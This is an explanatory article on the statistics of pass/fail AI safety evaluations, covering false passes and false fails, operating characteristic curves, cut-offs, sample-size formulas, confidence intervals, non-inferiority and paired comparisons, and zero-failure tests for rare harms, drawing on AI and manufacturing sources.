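# Statistical power and error rates of pass/fail AI evaluations when the variance is uncertain

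## What a pass/fail evaluation decides and how it can be wrong

AI developers run some evaluations before release to decide whether a model may go into a stated use. In such an evaluation, called a sign-off test, someone sets a standard in advance and a team measures whether the model's behavior meets it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes the practice among the association's members. A developer names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons, and then tests whether a new model has any of them. The findings inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

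Some developers attach a number to the standard. xAI (2025), the company behind the Grok models, published a risk management framework with quantitative thresholds in August 2025. A critical LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes one of them, an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". (xAI (2026) has since issued a newer framework, dated 30 June 2026.) The post argues that meeting such thresholds provides little evidence of safety, which is an objection to what the test measures. Even if the queries were perfectly chosen, the developer would have to estimate the model's answer rate from a limited number of them, and the estimate would vary from one test to the next. The test can therefore clear a dangerous model or hold back a safe one even when it is run correctly.

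### True rate, measured rate, limit and cut-off

Suppose a regulator lets a chat model go on sale only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 20% of the requests users will send it. (The 20% keeps the arithmetic easy; a limit for serious harm would have to be far lower.) The true rate is the share of all such requests that the model would answer harmfully, and nobody observes it. The evaluator can estimate it by drawing 100 requests, having the model answer each one once, and having a grader mark the harmful answers. If the grader marks 17, the measured rate is 17%.

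The regulator's 20% is a limit on the true rate. The evaluator also needs a cut-off, and the model passes if its measured rate is below it. The limit and the cut-off can differ, but people often confuse them because it is tempting to use 20% for both.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on a protocol for AI evaluation, contains a case where the tolerance and the measured rate needed to pass are far apart. One check allowed a true false-signal rate of up to 20%, a tolerance fixed beforehand. The evaluator produced no false signals in 20 components. The paper compares the tolerance with the highest true rate at which 20 components would still produce no false signals 5% of the time. This upper bound is 13.9%, so the check passed. One false signal, a measured rate of 5%, would have raised the bound to 21.6% and failed the check.

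How far a measured rate tends to be from the true rate depends on the variance of the results. If a harmful answer counts as 1, a harmless one counts as 0, and the true rate of harmful answers is 20%, the average result is 0.2. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. One result in five is 0.8 away (0.64 when squared) and the other four are 0.2 away (0.04 when squared), so the variance is 0.16. The mean of 100 independent results has a hundredth of this variance, 0.0016. The square root of 0.0016 is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. This is the standard error, the typical spread of the measured rate if the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh requests. About three in four of those repetitions would give a measured rate from 16% to 24%.

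That calculation assumes the 100 requests are independent. If they include batches of near-copies, the results within a batch are correlated and the real standard error is larger than 4 points.

### False passes and false fails

A sign-off test can make two kinds of error. A false pass clears a model whose true rate is at or above the limit, and a false fail refuses a model whose true rate is below it. The standard statistical names, Type I and Type II error, are ambiguous here because which error is which depends on the choice of null hypothesis, and papers differ in that choice.

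An evaluator has to choose a null hypothesis, the statement that a test assumes is true until the data make it hard to believe. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and a Type II error is failing to reject one that is false. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying language models with an imperfect grader, uses the null hypothesis that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit. The model is therefore presumed unsafe, and rejecting the null hypothesis means certifying it. In this setup, a Type I error certifies an unsafe model, and a Type II error fails to certify a safe one.

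Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, uses the opposite labels for the same kind of decision. A bad model that passes a test is a "miss", or Type II error, and a good model that fails is a "false alarm", or Type I error. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also takes "unsafe" as the alternative hypothesis, so releasing an unsafe model is a false negative.

Sources in manufacturing, which has used pass/fail sampling for much longer, also disagree about which error to call Type I. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses the term for accepting an inadequate production process. *OC Curves for Acceptance Sampling Options*, part of the documentation for the statistics software JMP, uses Type I for rejecting a good delivery (the producer's risk) and Type II for accepting a bad one (the consumer's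 risk).

| | Clearing what should not pass | Refusing what should pass |
|---|---|---|
| Terms from here on | False pass | False fail |
| Feng and colleagues | Type I | Type II |
| Jiang and Yang | Type I, false accept | Type II, false reject |
| Pollanen | Type II, miss | Type I, false alarm |
| *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* | False negative | False positive |
| JMP | Type II, consumer's risk | Type I, producer's risk |

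The confusion can do real damage. A developer who reports "a Type I error rate of 5%" may be promising that few models at the limit will get through, or only that few good models will be held up. The second promise is compatible with letting most of the dangerous ones through. (Which hypothesis ought to be the default is a question about the burden of proof, and the arithmetic does not settle it.)

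Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, so it can mean the probability of passing a safe model or of failing an unsafe one, depending on which hypothesis is the null. Here it means the probability of passing a model whose true rate equals a target value. The evaluator chooses this target safely below the limit, at a rate where the test should usually give a pass. With a limit of 20%, the target might be 10%.

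Either error is easy to eliminate if you ignore the other. For example, a test that fails every model never produces a false pass. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) makes this point about systems that decide when an AI's output is good enough to hand over. At the stricter setting, its proposed method released no output on the tasks where release would have been wrong. The paper also reports that the method released output on 77% of the tasks where release was possible. Both figures are needed to show that the method is useful.

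### Pass probability across the range of true rates

A sign-off test's false-pass and false-fail rates depend on the model's true rate. For example, a model with a true rate of 21% wrongly passes much more often than one with a true rate of 40%. The operating characteristic (OC) curve describes the test fully by plotting the probability of a pass against the true rate. According to *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, industry widely uses these curves for sampling plans used to decide whether to accept a delivery.

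Minitab's *What is an operating characteristic (OC) curve?* describes a buyer who inspects 52 pens from a shipment of 5,000. The buyer accepts the shipment with probability 0.957 if 1.5% of the pens are defective, and with probability 0.097 if 10% are defective. These figures are consistent with a rule that accepts the shipment when the sample contains at most two defective pens. At these probabilities, the buyer would reject about one in 23 shipments with 1.5% defects and accept about one in ten with 10% defects.

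The same calculation works for the chat model. The table gives the probability of a pass under the simplest rule, which requires a measured rate of harmful answers below 20%. That allows at most 19 harmful answers in 100 requests, or 79 in 400. The figures assume that results are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes.

| True rate | Pass probability, 100 requests | Pass probability, 400 requests |
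|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 15% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 18% | 66% | 84% |
| 20% (the limit) | 46% | 48% |
| 22% | 28% | 15% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

At or above the limit, each entry is a false-pass rate. Below the limit, the false-fail rate is 100% minus the entry, so a model at 18% fails about one time in three when the evaluator uses 100 requests. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), another manufacturing paper, also calculates both error rates from a single acceptance probability, then assigns a cost to each error.

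### A cut-off placed at the limit

More requests reduce most of the error rates in the table, but not the one for a model at the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% should not pass, yet it passes 46% of the time with 100 requests, 48% with 400 and 49.6% with 10,000.

The reason is simple enough. Measured rates scatter around the true rate, about half above it and half below. If the cut-off sits exactly at the true rate, about half of them fall on the passing side. More requests squeeze the scatter together but leave its centre where it was. (The figures stay slightly under 50% because a measured rate of exactly 20% counts as a fail, and such ties become rarer as the sample grows.)

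Jiang and Yang prove the equivalent result for factories. Their measure is the process capability index, which expresses how comfortably a production process stays within its tolerances; a common rule approves the process if the estimated index is at least 1.33. A higher index is better, so their curve runs in the opposite direction to the one for harmful answers. Turned round to fit the chat model, their formula is

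$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\text{cut-off} - \text{true rate}}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a distance in standard errors into a probability. At a distance of zero Φ is one half, and the sample size drops out. For a model at 15%, with 100 requests, the distance is 5 points and the standard error about 3.6, which gives 92%; the exact count in the table is 89%. In Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Nonlinear Amplification of Finite-Sample Uncertainty in Capability-Based Decisions*, a simulation with 5,000 repetitions at each sample size shows the same thing: the pass probability of a process exactly at the threshold stays close to 0.5.

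A wrong verdict on a model very close to the 20% limit does little harm, since a model at 20.1% is about as dangerous as one at 19.9%. But with 100 requests, the verdict is doubtful over a wide region around the limit. A model at 25%, a quarter over the limit, still passes one time in ten. The width of this region shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

How much this matters in practice depends on how many candidates are near the limit, which varies a good deal in manufacturing. Jiang and Yang examined 880 product dimensions, each measured 32 times, and resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times to see how often the verdict would flip. It never flipped for the median dimension, but for 7.8% of dimensions it flipped in more than a fifth of the resamples. Under 5% of the dimensions in that dataset had an estimated index within 0.10 of the threshold, compared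 with 30% in the 500-dimension dataset of their *Nonlinear Amplification* paper. They suggest that one reason for crowding near the threshold is that a firm may tune a process to be just good enough, because anything better costs more. A developer that keeps adjusting a model until it meets a safety limit would also end up with models near the limit.

The Frontier Model Forum report recognises part of the problem. It argues that even a large measurement error would not change the conclusion if the result is far from a threshold, but a small difference in a benchmark score could matter if the result is close to one. It adds that developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. However, the report mentions error margins only as something that results "may include".

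The remedy is to move the cut-off to the safe side of the limit. Jiang and Yang add a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With 32 measurements, a process must score 1.62 to be accepted as meeting the threshold of 1.33, and the chance of accepting a process exactly at the threshold drops from about 50% to about 5%. Feng and colleagues build the margin into their test. With a perfect grader, their cut-off is the limit minus 1.645 standard errors, which gives a false-pass rate of 5% at the limit. For the chat model and 100 requests, the cut-off is 20% minus 6.6 percentage points, or 13.4%, so the model can give at most 13 harmful answers and still pass.

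Under this rule, a model exactly at the limit passes 4.7% of the time instead of 46%. A model at the target value of 10% still passes 88% of the time, which is the power of the test. Models between the target and the limit are safe by the regulator's own standard, but they now fail more often. One with a true rate of 15% fails about two times in three. Moving the cut-off back up would let more of these models pass, but also more dangerous ones. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the evaluator needs a smaller standard error.

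## How sample size and effect size set the error rates

Evaluators usually reduce the standard error by testing more items. They can calculate how many they need before the evaluation starts, once they have chosen the limit, the target value, the false-pass rate to accept at the limit and the power to require at the target.

### The cut-off and the sample-size formula

Let $p_0$ be the limit, $p_1$ the target value and $n$ the number of independent items, with one run of each. At the limit, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean, so the cut-off for a 5% false-pass rate at the limit is

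$$c = p_0 - z_a\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

where $z_a$ is 1.645. Models above the limit pass less often than that, so 5% is the highest false-pass rate the test can have.

The measured rates of a model at the target scatter around $p_1$. For this model to pass 80% of the time, the cut-off has to be 0.842 standard errors above $p_1$, since 80% of a normal distribution lies below that point:

$$c = p_1 + z_b\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

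where $z_b$ is 0.842. The same cut-off has to satisfy both equations. Setting them equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left[\frac{z_a\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_b\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right]^2$$

The denominator is the effect size, the gap between the limit and the target. Because this gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

For the chat model with a limit of 20% and a target of 10%, the two square roots are 0.4 and 0.3. The numerator is 1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3, or 0.910. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 and squaring gives 82.9, so the evaluator needs 83 requests. With a target of 15%, the evaluator needs 368. Halving the gap would by itself quadruple the number of requests, and the increase is slightly larger because results vary more at a true rate of 15% than at 10%.

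| Target (limit 20%) | Items for 80% power | Items for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 | 40 |
| 10% | 83 | 109 |
| 15% | 368 | 498 |
| 18% | 2,408 | 3,308 |

The required sample size depends far more on the effect size here than on the error rates. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more requests, and cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% raises the first design from 83 requests to 140. Moving the target from 10% to 18% multiplies the number of requests by 29. A distant target therefore suits an evaluator with a small budget, but only if the developer can build a model that good. A model with a true rate of 15% passes the 83-request test only 28% of the time.

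Correlated items would push all of these figures up.

### Checking the design with exact probabilities

The formula treats the measured rate as continuous, but harmful answers come in whole numbers. With 83 requests, the cut-off of 12.8% corresponds to 10.6 harmful answers, so a model passes if it gives at most 10. Under the exact binomial distribution, a model at the limit passes 4.1% of the time and a model at the target passes 79.5% of the time. The approximate figures were 5% and 80%, which are off by about one percentage point and half a point respectively.

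The maximum number of harmful answers must be a whole number, which also makes the power rise and fall as the sample grows. With 82 requests and the same maximum of 10, the false-pass rate at the limit is 4.6% and the power is 80.6%, so this slightly smaller test meets both requirements. With 87 requests, the maximum must still be 10, and the power falls to 75%. With 88, the evaluator can allow 11 harmful answers, and the power recovers to 83%. Calculating the exact probabilities for several sample sizes near the formula's answer can therefore help the evaluator choose one.

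### What a fixed benchmark can detect

Often the evaluator cannot choose $n$ because the benchmark already exists. The evaluator can then solve the formula for the smallest detectable effect, which is the smallest gap between the true rate and the limit at which the test has the required power. With a limit of 20% and 100 requests, this gap is 9.2 percentage points, so only models with a true rate of 10.8% or lower pass at least 80% of the time. With 400 requests, it is 4.8 points. If the developer expects the new model's true rate to be about 15%, the evaluator can know before running the 100-request benchmark that the model will probably fail.

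A small test does even more damage when the evaluator presumes that the model is safe, because shrinking the test makes it easier to pass. Suppose the rule is to hold the model back only if its measured rate of harmful answers is significantly above 20%, at the usual 5% level. With 20 requests, that takes at least eight harmful answers. A model with a true rate of 30% then passes 77% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% passes 42% of the time. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns against the underlying mistake, pointing out that a non-significant result is consistent both with two methods being equivalent and with a test too weak to tell them apart.

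### Normal-approximation intervals on small benchmarks

Many evaluators report a confidence interval with the score, and a natural rule is to pass a model if the whole interval lies below the limit. The most common 95% interval uses the normal approximation. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that rate. The interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions. Its coverage is the percentage of repetitions in which it actually contains it.

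Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the coverage by simulation. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), which makes 80,000 datasets, and they repeated this with five random seeds. Because they set the true accuracies themselves, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

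With 100 items, the 95% normal interval missed the true value in 7.5% of cases instead of the intended 5%, and it did worse on smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also missed too often. One reason is that the estimated standard error is too small when the measured rate is near 0 or 1. If a model gets every item right or every item wrong, the interval has zero width.

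Bowyer and colleagues compare three replacements. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate true rate instead of at the measured one. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. A Bayesian interval first treats all true rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and regard Clopper–Pearson as wider than necessary. They also found that when items come in related groups, only a Bayesian method that models the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

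Their simulation averages over all possible true rates and counts intervals that miss the true rate on either side. A sign-off test depends only on misses in one direction when the true rate is at the limit. The table therefore applies one-sided versions of the four methods to the chat model, which passes if the 95% upper bound is below 20%.

| Method | 20 requests: most harmful answers allowed | False-pass rate at the limit | 83 requests: most harmful answers allowed | False-pass rate at the limit |
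|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard error from the measured rate | 1 | 6.9% | 11 | 7.6% |
| Wilson | 1 | 6.9% | 10 | 4.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0 | 1.2% | 10 | 4.1% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0 | 1.2% | 10 | 4.1% |

With 83 requests, the normal interval allows one more harmful answer than the others, which nearly doubles the false-pass rate. The cut-off derived earlier avoids this because, like the Wilson method, it calculates the standard error from the limit. With 20 requests, even the Wilson method's false-pass rate exceeds 5%. Clopper–Pearson keeps the rate at or below 5% for every sample size, which is a good reason to accept its wider interval when a test is supposed to guarantee a maximum false-pass rate. However, with 20 requests, a model at the 10% target passes only 12% of the time under Clopper–Pearson.

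The choice of interval hardly matters on large benchmarks. With 400 requests, the normal interval's false-pass rate at the limit is about 5.7%. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because it depends on the setting. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples. They also expect small benchmarks to become more common, because specialised items are expensive. Labelling the 510 documents in CUAD, a legal-contract benchmark, cost an estimated $2 million.

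### "No worse than the previous model"

Developers can also defend a release by comparing it with the model already in use. To test the claim that the new model is no worse, the evaluator sets a margin, which is the largest increase in the harm rate they will tolerate. The null hypothesis of this non-inferiority test is that the new model's harm rate is higher by at least the margin. The new model passes if the measured increase plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives the equivalent test for accuracy, where the signs are reversed because a higher score is better.

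The easier and more tempting rule, "no detected harm", is to release the new model unless it scores significantly worse than the old one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare this rule with the non-inferiority test in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their example, the new model's true score is 0.20 below the old one's, four times the tolerated loss of 0.05, and the standard error of the difference is 0.10. The probability of releasing this model is 0.558 under the "no detected harm" rule and 0.00083 under the non-inferiority test.

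Another simulation tested a new model whose true loss of 0.022 was just above the permitted 0.020, using 512 observations and 20,000 trials. The "no detected harm" rule released the model in 92.7% of trials, while the exact non-inferiority test released it in 2.9%. Comparing the measured loss with the tolerance released it in 41%, a familiar result of placing the cut-off at the limit. When 32 groups of items were tracked separately, the "no detected harm" rule did even worse, at 99.7%, because dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among the groups made each alarm harder to trigger. The first example is still more worrying than this one because its loss is far beyond the tolerance.

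A non-inferiority test can also be so weak that nothing passes. In an experiment with small networks that recognise handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and tolerated a loss of 3 percentage points. Every candidate failed in every run, including networks with slightly higher average accuracy than the old one. Their test used a bound that assumes nothing about the scores except their range, and with 36 images this bound subtracts about 41 points from the measured difference. A candidate would have had to beat the old network by 38 points on every digit, and the old network was already right about 95% of the time. By their own formula, roughly 30,600 images per digit would be enough for an equally good network to pass 80% of the time. (A test that took account of the actual variance would need fewer.)

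A developer who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any model pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) therefore requires the margin to be set beforehand, based on the smallest difference that matters in practice or a tolerance already stated. It uses 2 points for accuracy and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points, about 16 of its 542 coding tasks, to judge whether models still work as well after compression. For comparison, the smallest gain from moving from a 3-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter one was 5.2 points. The compressed 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, with an adjusted p-value below 0.001. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters narrowly failed, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the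 usual 0.05 threshold.

Some tests that sound similar to non-inferiority tests have a different null hypothesis. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a test of whether a change such as a faster implementation has damaged a model, and reports that the test can detect accuracy drops of 0.3%. Its null hypothesis is that the model did not get worse. This suits a search for bugs, but a non-significant result does not establish non-inferiority.

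Even a well-run non-inferiority test doesn't show whether the new model meets the absolute limit. If the old model was above 20%, the new one may be too. Zhang and colleagues point out that small losses can also accumulate over successive releases. They suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference model, or keeping a running budget for the total loss.

### Comparing two models item by item

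A comparison is more precise if both models answer the same items. Some items are hard for nearly every model, and looking at the difference on each item removes much of this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended this paired analysis for language models and gave a sample-size formula for it:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\delta^2}$$

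$D$ is the difference between the two models' scores on an item, and $\delta$ is the average difference the evaluator wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.842. The variance of $D$ equals the sum of the two models' variances minus twice their covariance, so the more the models' high and low scores fall on the same items, the fewer items the evaluator needs.

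In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and he concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. The example uses a variance of 1/9, but his stated assumptions (scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5) give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to 727 questions. He also shows that on a benchmark fixed at 198 questions, going from one run per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5, again with a variance of 1/9.

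The same formula works for non-inferiority tests, with the margin in place of $\delta$ and 1.645 in place of 1.96. Suppose the old and new chat models both answer 10% of requests harmfully, and the evaluator will tolerate an increase of 2 percentage points. If each model gets its own set of requests, the variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the evaluator needs 2,783 requests per model. If both models get the same requests and disagree on 6% of them, the variance is 0.06 and 928 requests are enough.

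Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain from pairing on real data, using every pair of five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, for 40 comparisons in total. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula used to calculate this to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.) Even with pairing, the benchmark had too few questions in 11 of the 40 comparisons for 80% power to detect a gap as large as the one observed. These 11 included every gap of 2 points or less and none above 5 points.

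He also found that standard software makes it easy to get the sample size wrong. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, a test needs 1,028 questions to reach 80% power. Three of the five formulas and programs he tried, including the widely used G*Power, give the sample size for one of two separate groups. A user who adjusts this figure for the correlation, as seems natural, gets 515 questions, which gives a power of about 51%.

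The choice between exact and approximate tests can also change whether a difference is statistically significant. On the HellaSwag benchmark, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The approximate paired test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact one gave 0.054, so the difference was significant at the 5% level only under the approximate test. In Kotawala's simulations of tests designed for 80% power, the approximate version had a median power of 79% and the exact version 76%.

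### Detecting a change in a rare harm

Evaluations need many more prompts when harmful answers are rare. Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how many prompts it takes to detect that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1%. For 80% power, it takes 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test at the 5% level, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. The two variances sum to only about 0.015, but the effect size is half a percentage point, and its square is 0.000025. Showing that a single model at 0.5% is below a fixed limit of 1% takes fewer prompts, about 1,990 by the formula at the start of this section, because only one measured rate contributes noise. The non-inferiority claim takes more, about 4,900 separate prompts for each model if both are at 1% and the margin is half a point.

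Kaur then estimated the power of eight existing test suites to detect the same halving, using 8,000 simulated evaluations for each. None reached 80%.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had adequate power. The suites differ only in size in these calculations, because Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every suite and treated the prompts as independent. She acknowledges that the suites measure different things. The 250 XSTest prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore describe what a suite of a given size could detect under her assumptions and do not rank the suites by quality.

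Her simulated test also treats the two models' results as independent, although in practice both models usually answer the same prompts. Pairing the results by prompt could considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. In the most favourable case, where every prompt that gets a harmful answer from the new model also gets one from the old model, an exact one-sided paired test would need about 1,350 prompts, which is still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

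## Rare failures and what a clean result proves

A rare failure often doesn't occur during a test of modest size. A clean result, meaning that the grader found no failure in any of the model's outputs, could therefore come from a safe model or from a dangerous one that happened not to fail. The strength of the evidence for safety depends on how often a dangerous model would also produce a clean result.

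### The zero-failure test and the rule of three

Call one independent test of the model a trial, for example one item run once. A model with true failure rate $p$ gets through a single trial without failing with probability $1-p$, so it gets through $n$ of them with probability

$$P(\text{clean result}) = (1-p)^n$$

The simplest sign-off test for a rare failure is the zero-failure test, which passes a model only if it has no failures in $n$ trials. To keep the false-pass rate at or below 5%, the evaluator sets $p$ to the limit and finds the smallest $n$ for which the probability of a clean result is at most 5%. If the limit is 5%, a model at the limit has a 5.1% chance of no failures in 58 trials and a 4.8% chance in 59, so the test needs 59 trials. Accepting a false-pass rate of 10% lowers this to 45, the number that *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing agents trained by reinforcement learning,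 gives for the same limit. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) notes that the zero-failure test is a special case of the exact binomial test, so it needs no normal approximation.

The same equation gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 3% after 100 clean trials and about 0.3% after 1,000.

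This shortcut, the rule of three, comes from medicine. The medical literature first discussed it in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand discussed it in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero, provided the sample has more than 30 patients. The rule gives 10% for 30 trials, where the exact bound is 9.5%, and 30% for 10 trials, where the exact bound is 26%.

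The bound is the highest failure rate that the test could not rule out, but it is easy to misread as an estimate of the rate itself. A small test can rule out only high rates. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw in the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect appear more common than it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together also makes them too pessimistic. Suppose a model has no failures in 100 trials for each of two kinds of harm. Adding the two bounds gives 6% for the combined rate, but a model with a combined rate of 3% would produce both clean results only about 5% of the time.

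The probability that the true rate is below a 95% bound also depends on what was known before the test, so it need not be 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include this knowledge openly in the calculation, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose experience with earlier models justifies a prior with a mean failure rate of 1%, worth as much as 99 clean trials. After 59 real clean trials, the Bayesian upper bound is 1.9% instead of 5%, but the prior contributes more to that result than the trials do. A developer who wants a release has an interest in a favourable prior, so a regulator should also ask for the bound from the trials alone.

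### Allowing one or two failures

Among plans with a 5% false-pass rate, the zero-failure test needs the fewest trials, but it also fails many safe models. The table compares its pass probabilities with those of two larger plans for the same limit of 5%.

| Plan | True rate 10% | 5% (the limit) | 2% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no failure allowed | 0.2% | 4.8% | 30% | 55% | 94% |
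| 93 trials, at most one failure | 0.06% | 5.0% | 44% | 76% | 99.6% |
| 124 trials, at most two failures | 0.02% | 5.0% | 55% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A model with a true failure rate of 1% is well below the limit, yet the 59-trial plan fails it almost half the time. Roughly doubling the number of trials, to 124, reduces this false-fail rate to 13%. For 80% power, the true failure rate can be at most 0.38% under the 59-trial plan, about a thirteenth of the limit, and at most 1.24% under the 124-trial plan.

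The evaluator has to choose the plan before seeing any results. Suppose an evaluator who sees one failure in the first 59 trials adds 34 more to switch to the second plan. A model at the limit now passes 7.5% of the time, or 9.3% if the evaluator is also willing to move on to the third plan. *CORE-RL* suggests saving effort by adding trials only while certification is still feasible given the early results. That is sensible, but an evaluator who does so can't simply apply the fixed-sample bound at each stage. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, says that stopping rules that depend on the results need a sequential method.

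### How far a clean result should change the odds

A limit of 5% would be far too high for a catastrophic harm. Kaur works through much lower rates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, which compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, its harm rate has an elevated value $p_u$. Under the other, it has an acceptable value $p_s$. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

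$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence. For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073 and the probability falls to 7%. A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence against the higher rate when the harm is fairly common, but provides very little evidence when the harm is ten times as rare.

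Kaur also calculates the probability of a "false certification", which is $(1-p)^n$, the false-pass rate of a zero-failure test with the limit at $p$.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
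| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight suites in her audit has 2,100 prompts. At a rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight are big enough to keep false certification below 5%. None is big enough at 1 in 1,000. (The 59.4% for 520 prompts does not mean that a model with a clean result has a 59.4% chance of being dangerous. It means that 59.4% of models with this harm rate would produce a clean result.)

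The number of prompts an evaluator needs depends on the strength of the claim. In the next table, also from Kaur, the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| Claim after a clean result | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
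| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

An evaluator can state an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result of any size. A clean result on 520 prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Kaur says that a laboratory testing for a harm whose rate might be 1 in 10,000 should report this bound, not merely that it observed no harmful outputs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* arrives at the same 2,995 for false accusations by a text detector. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 human documents trigger an alert takes at least 2,995 human documents, none of which trigger one.

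### The boundary for feasible benchmarks

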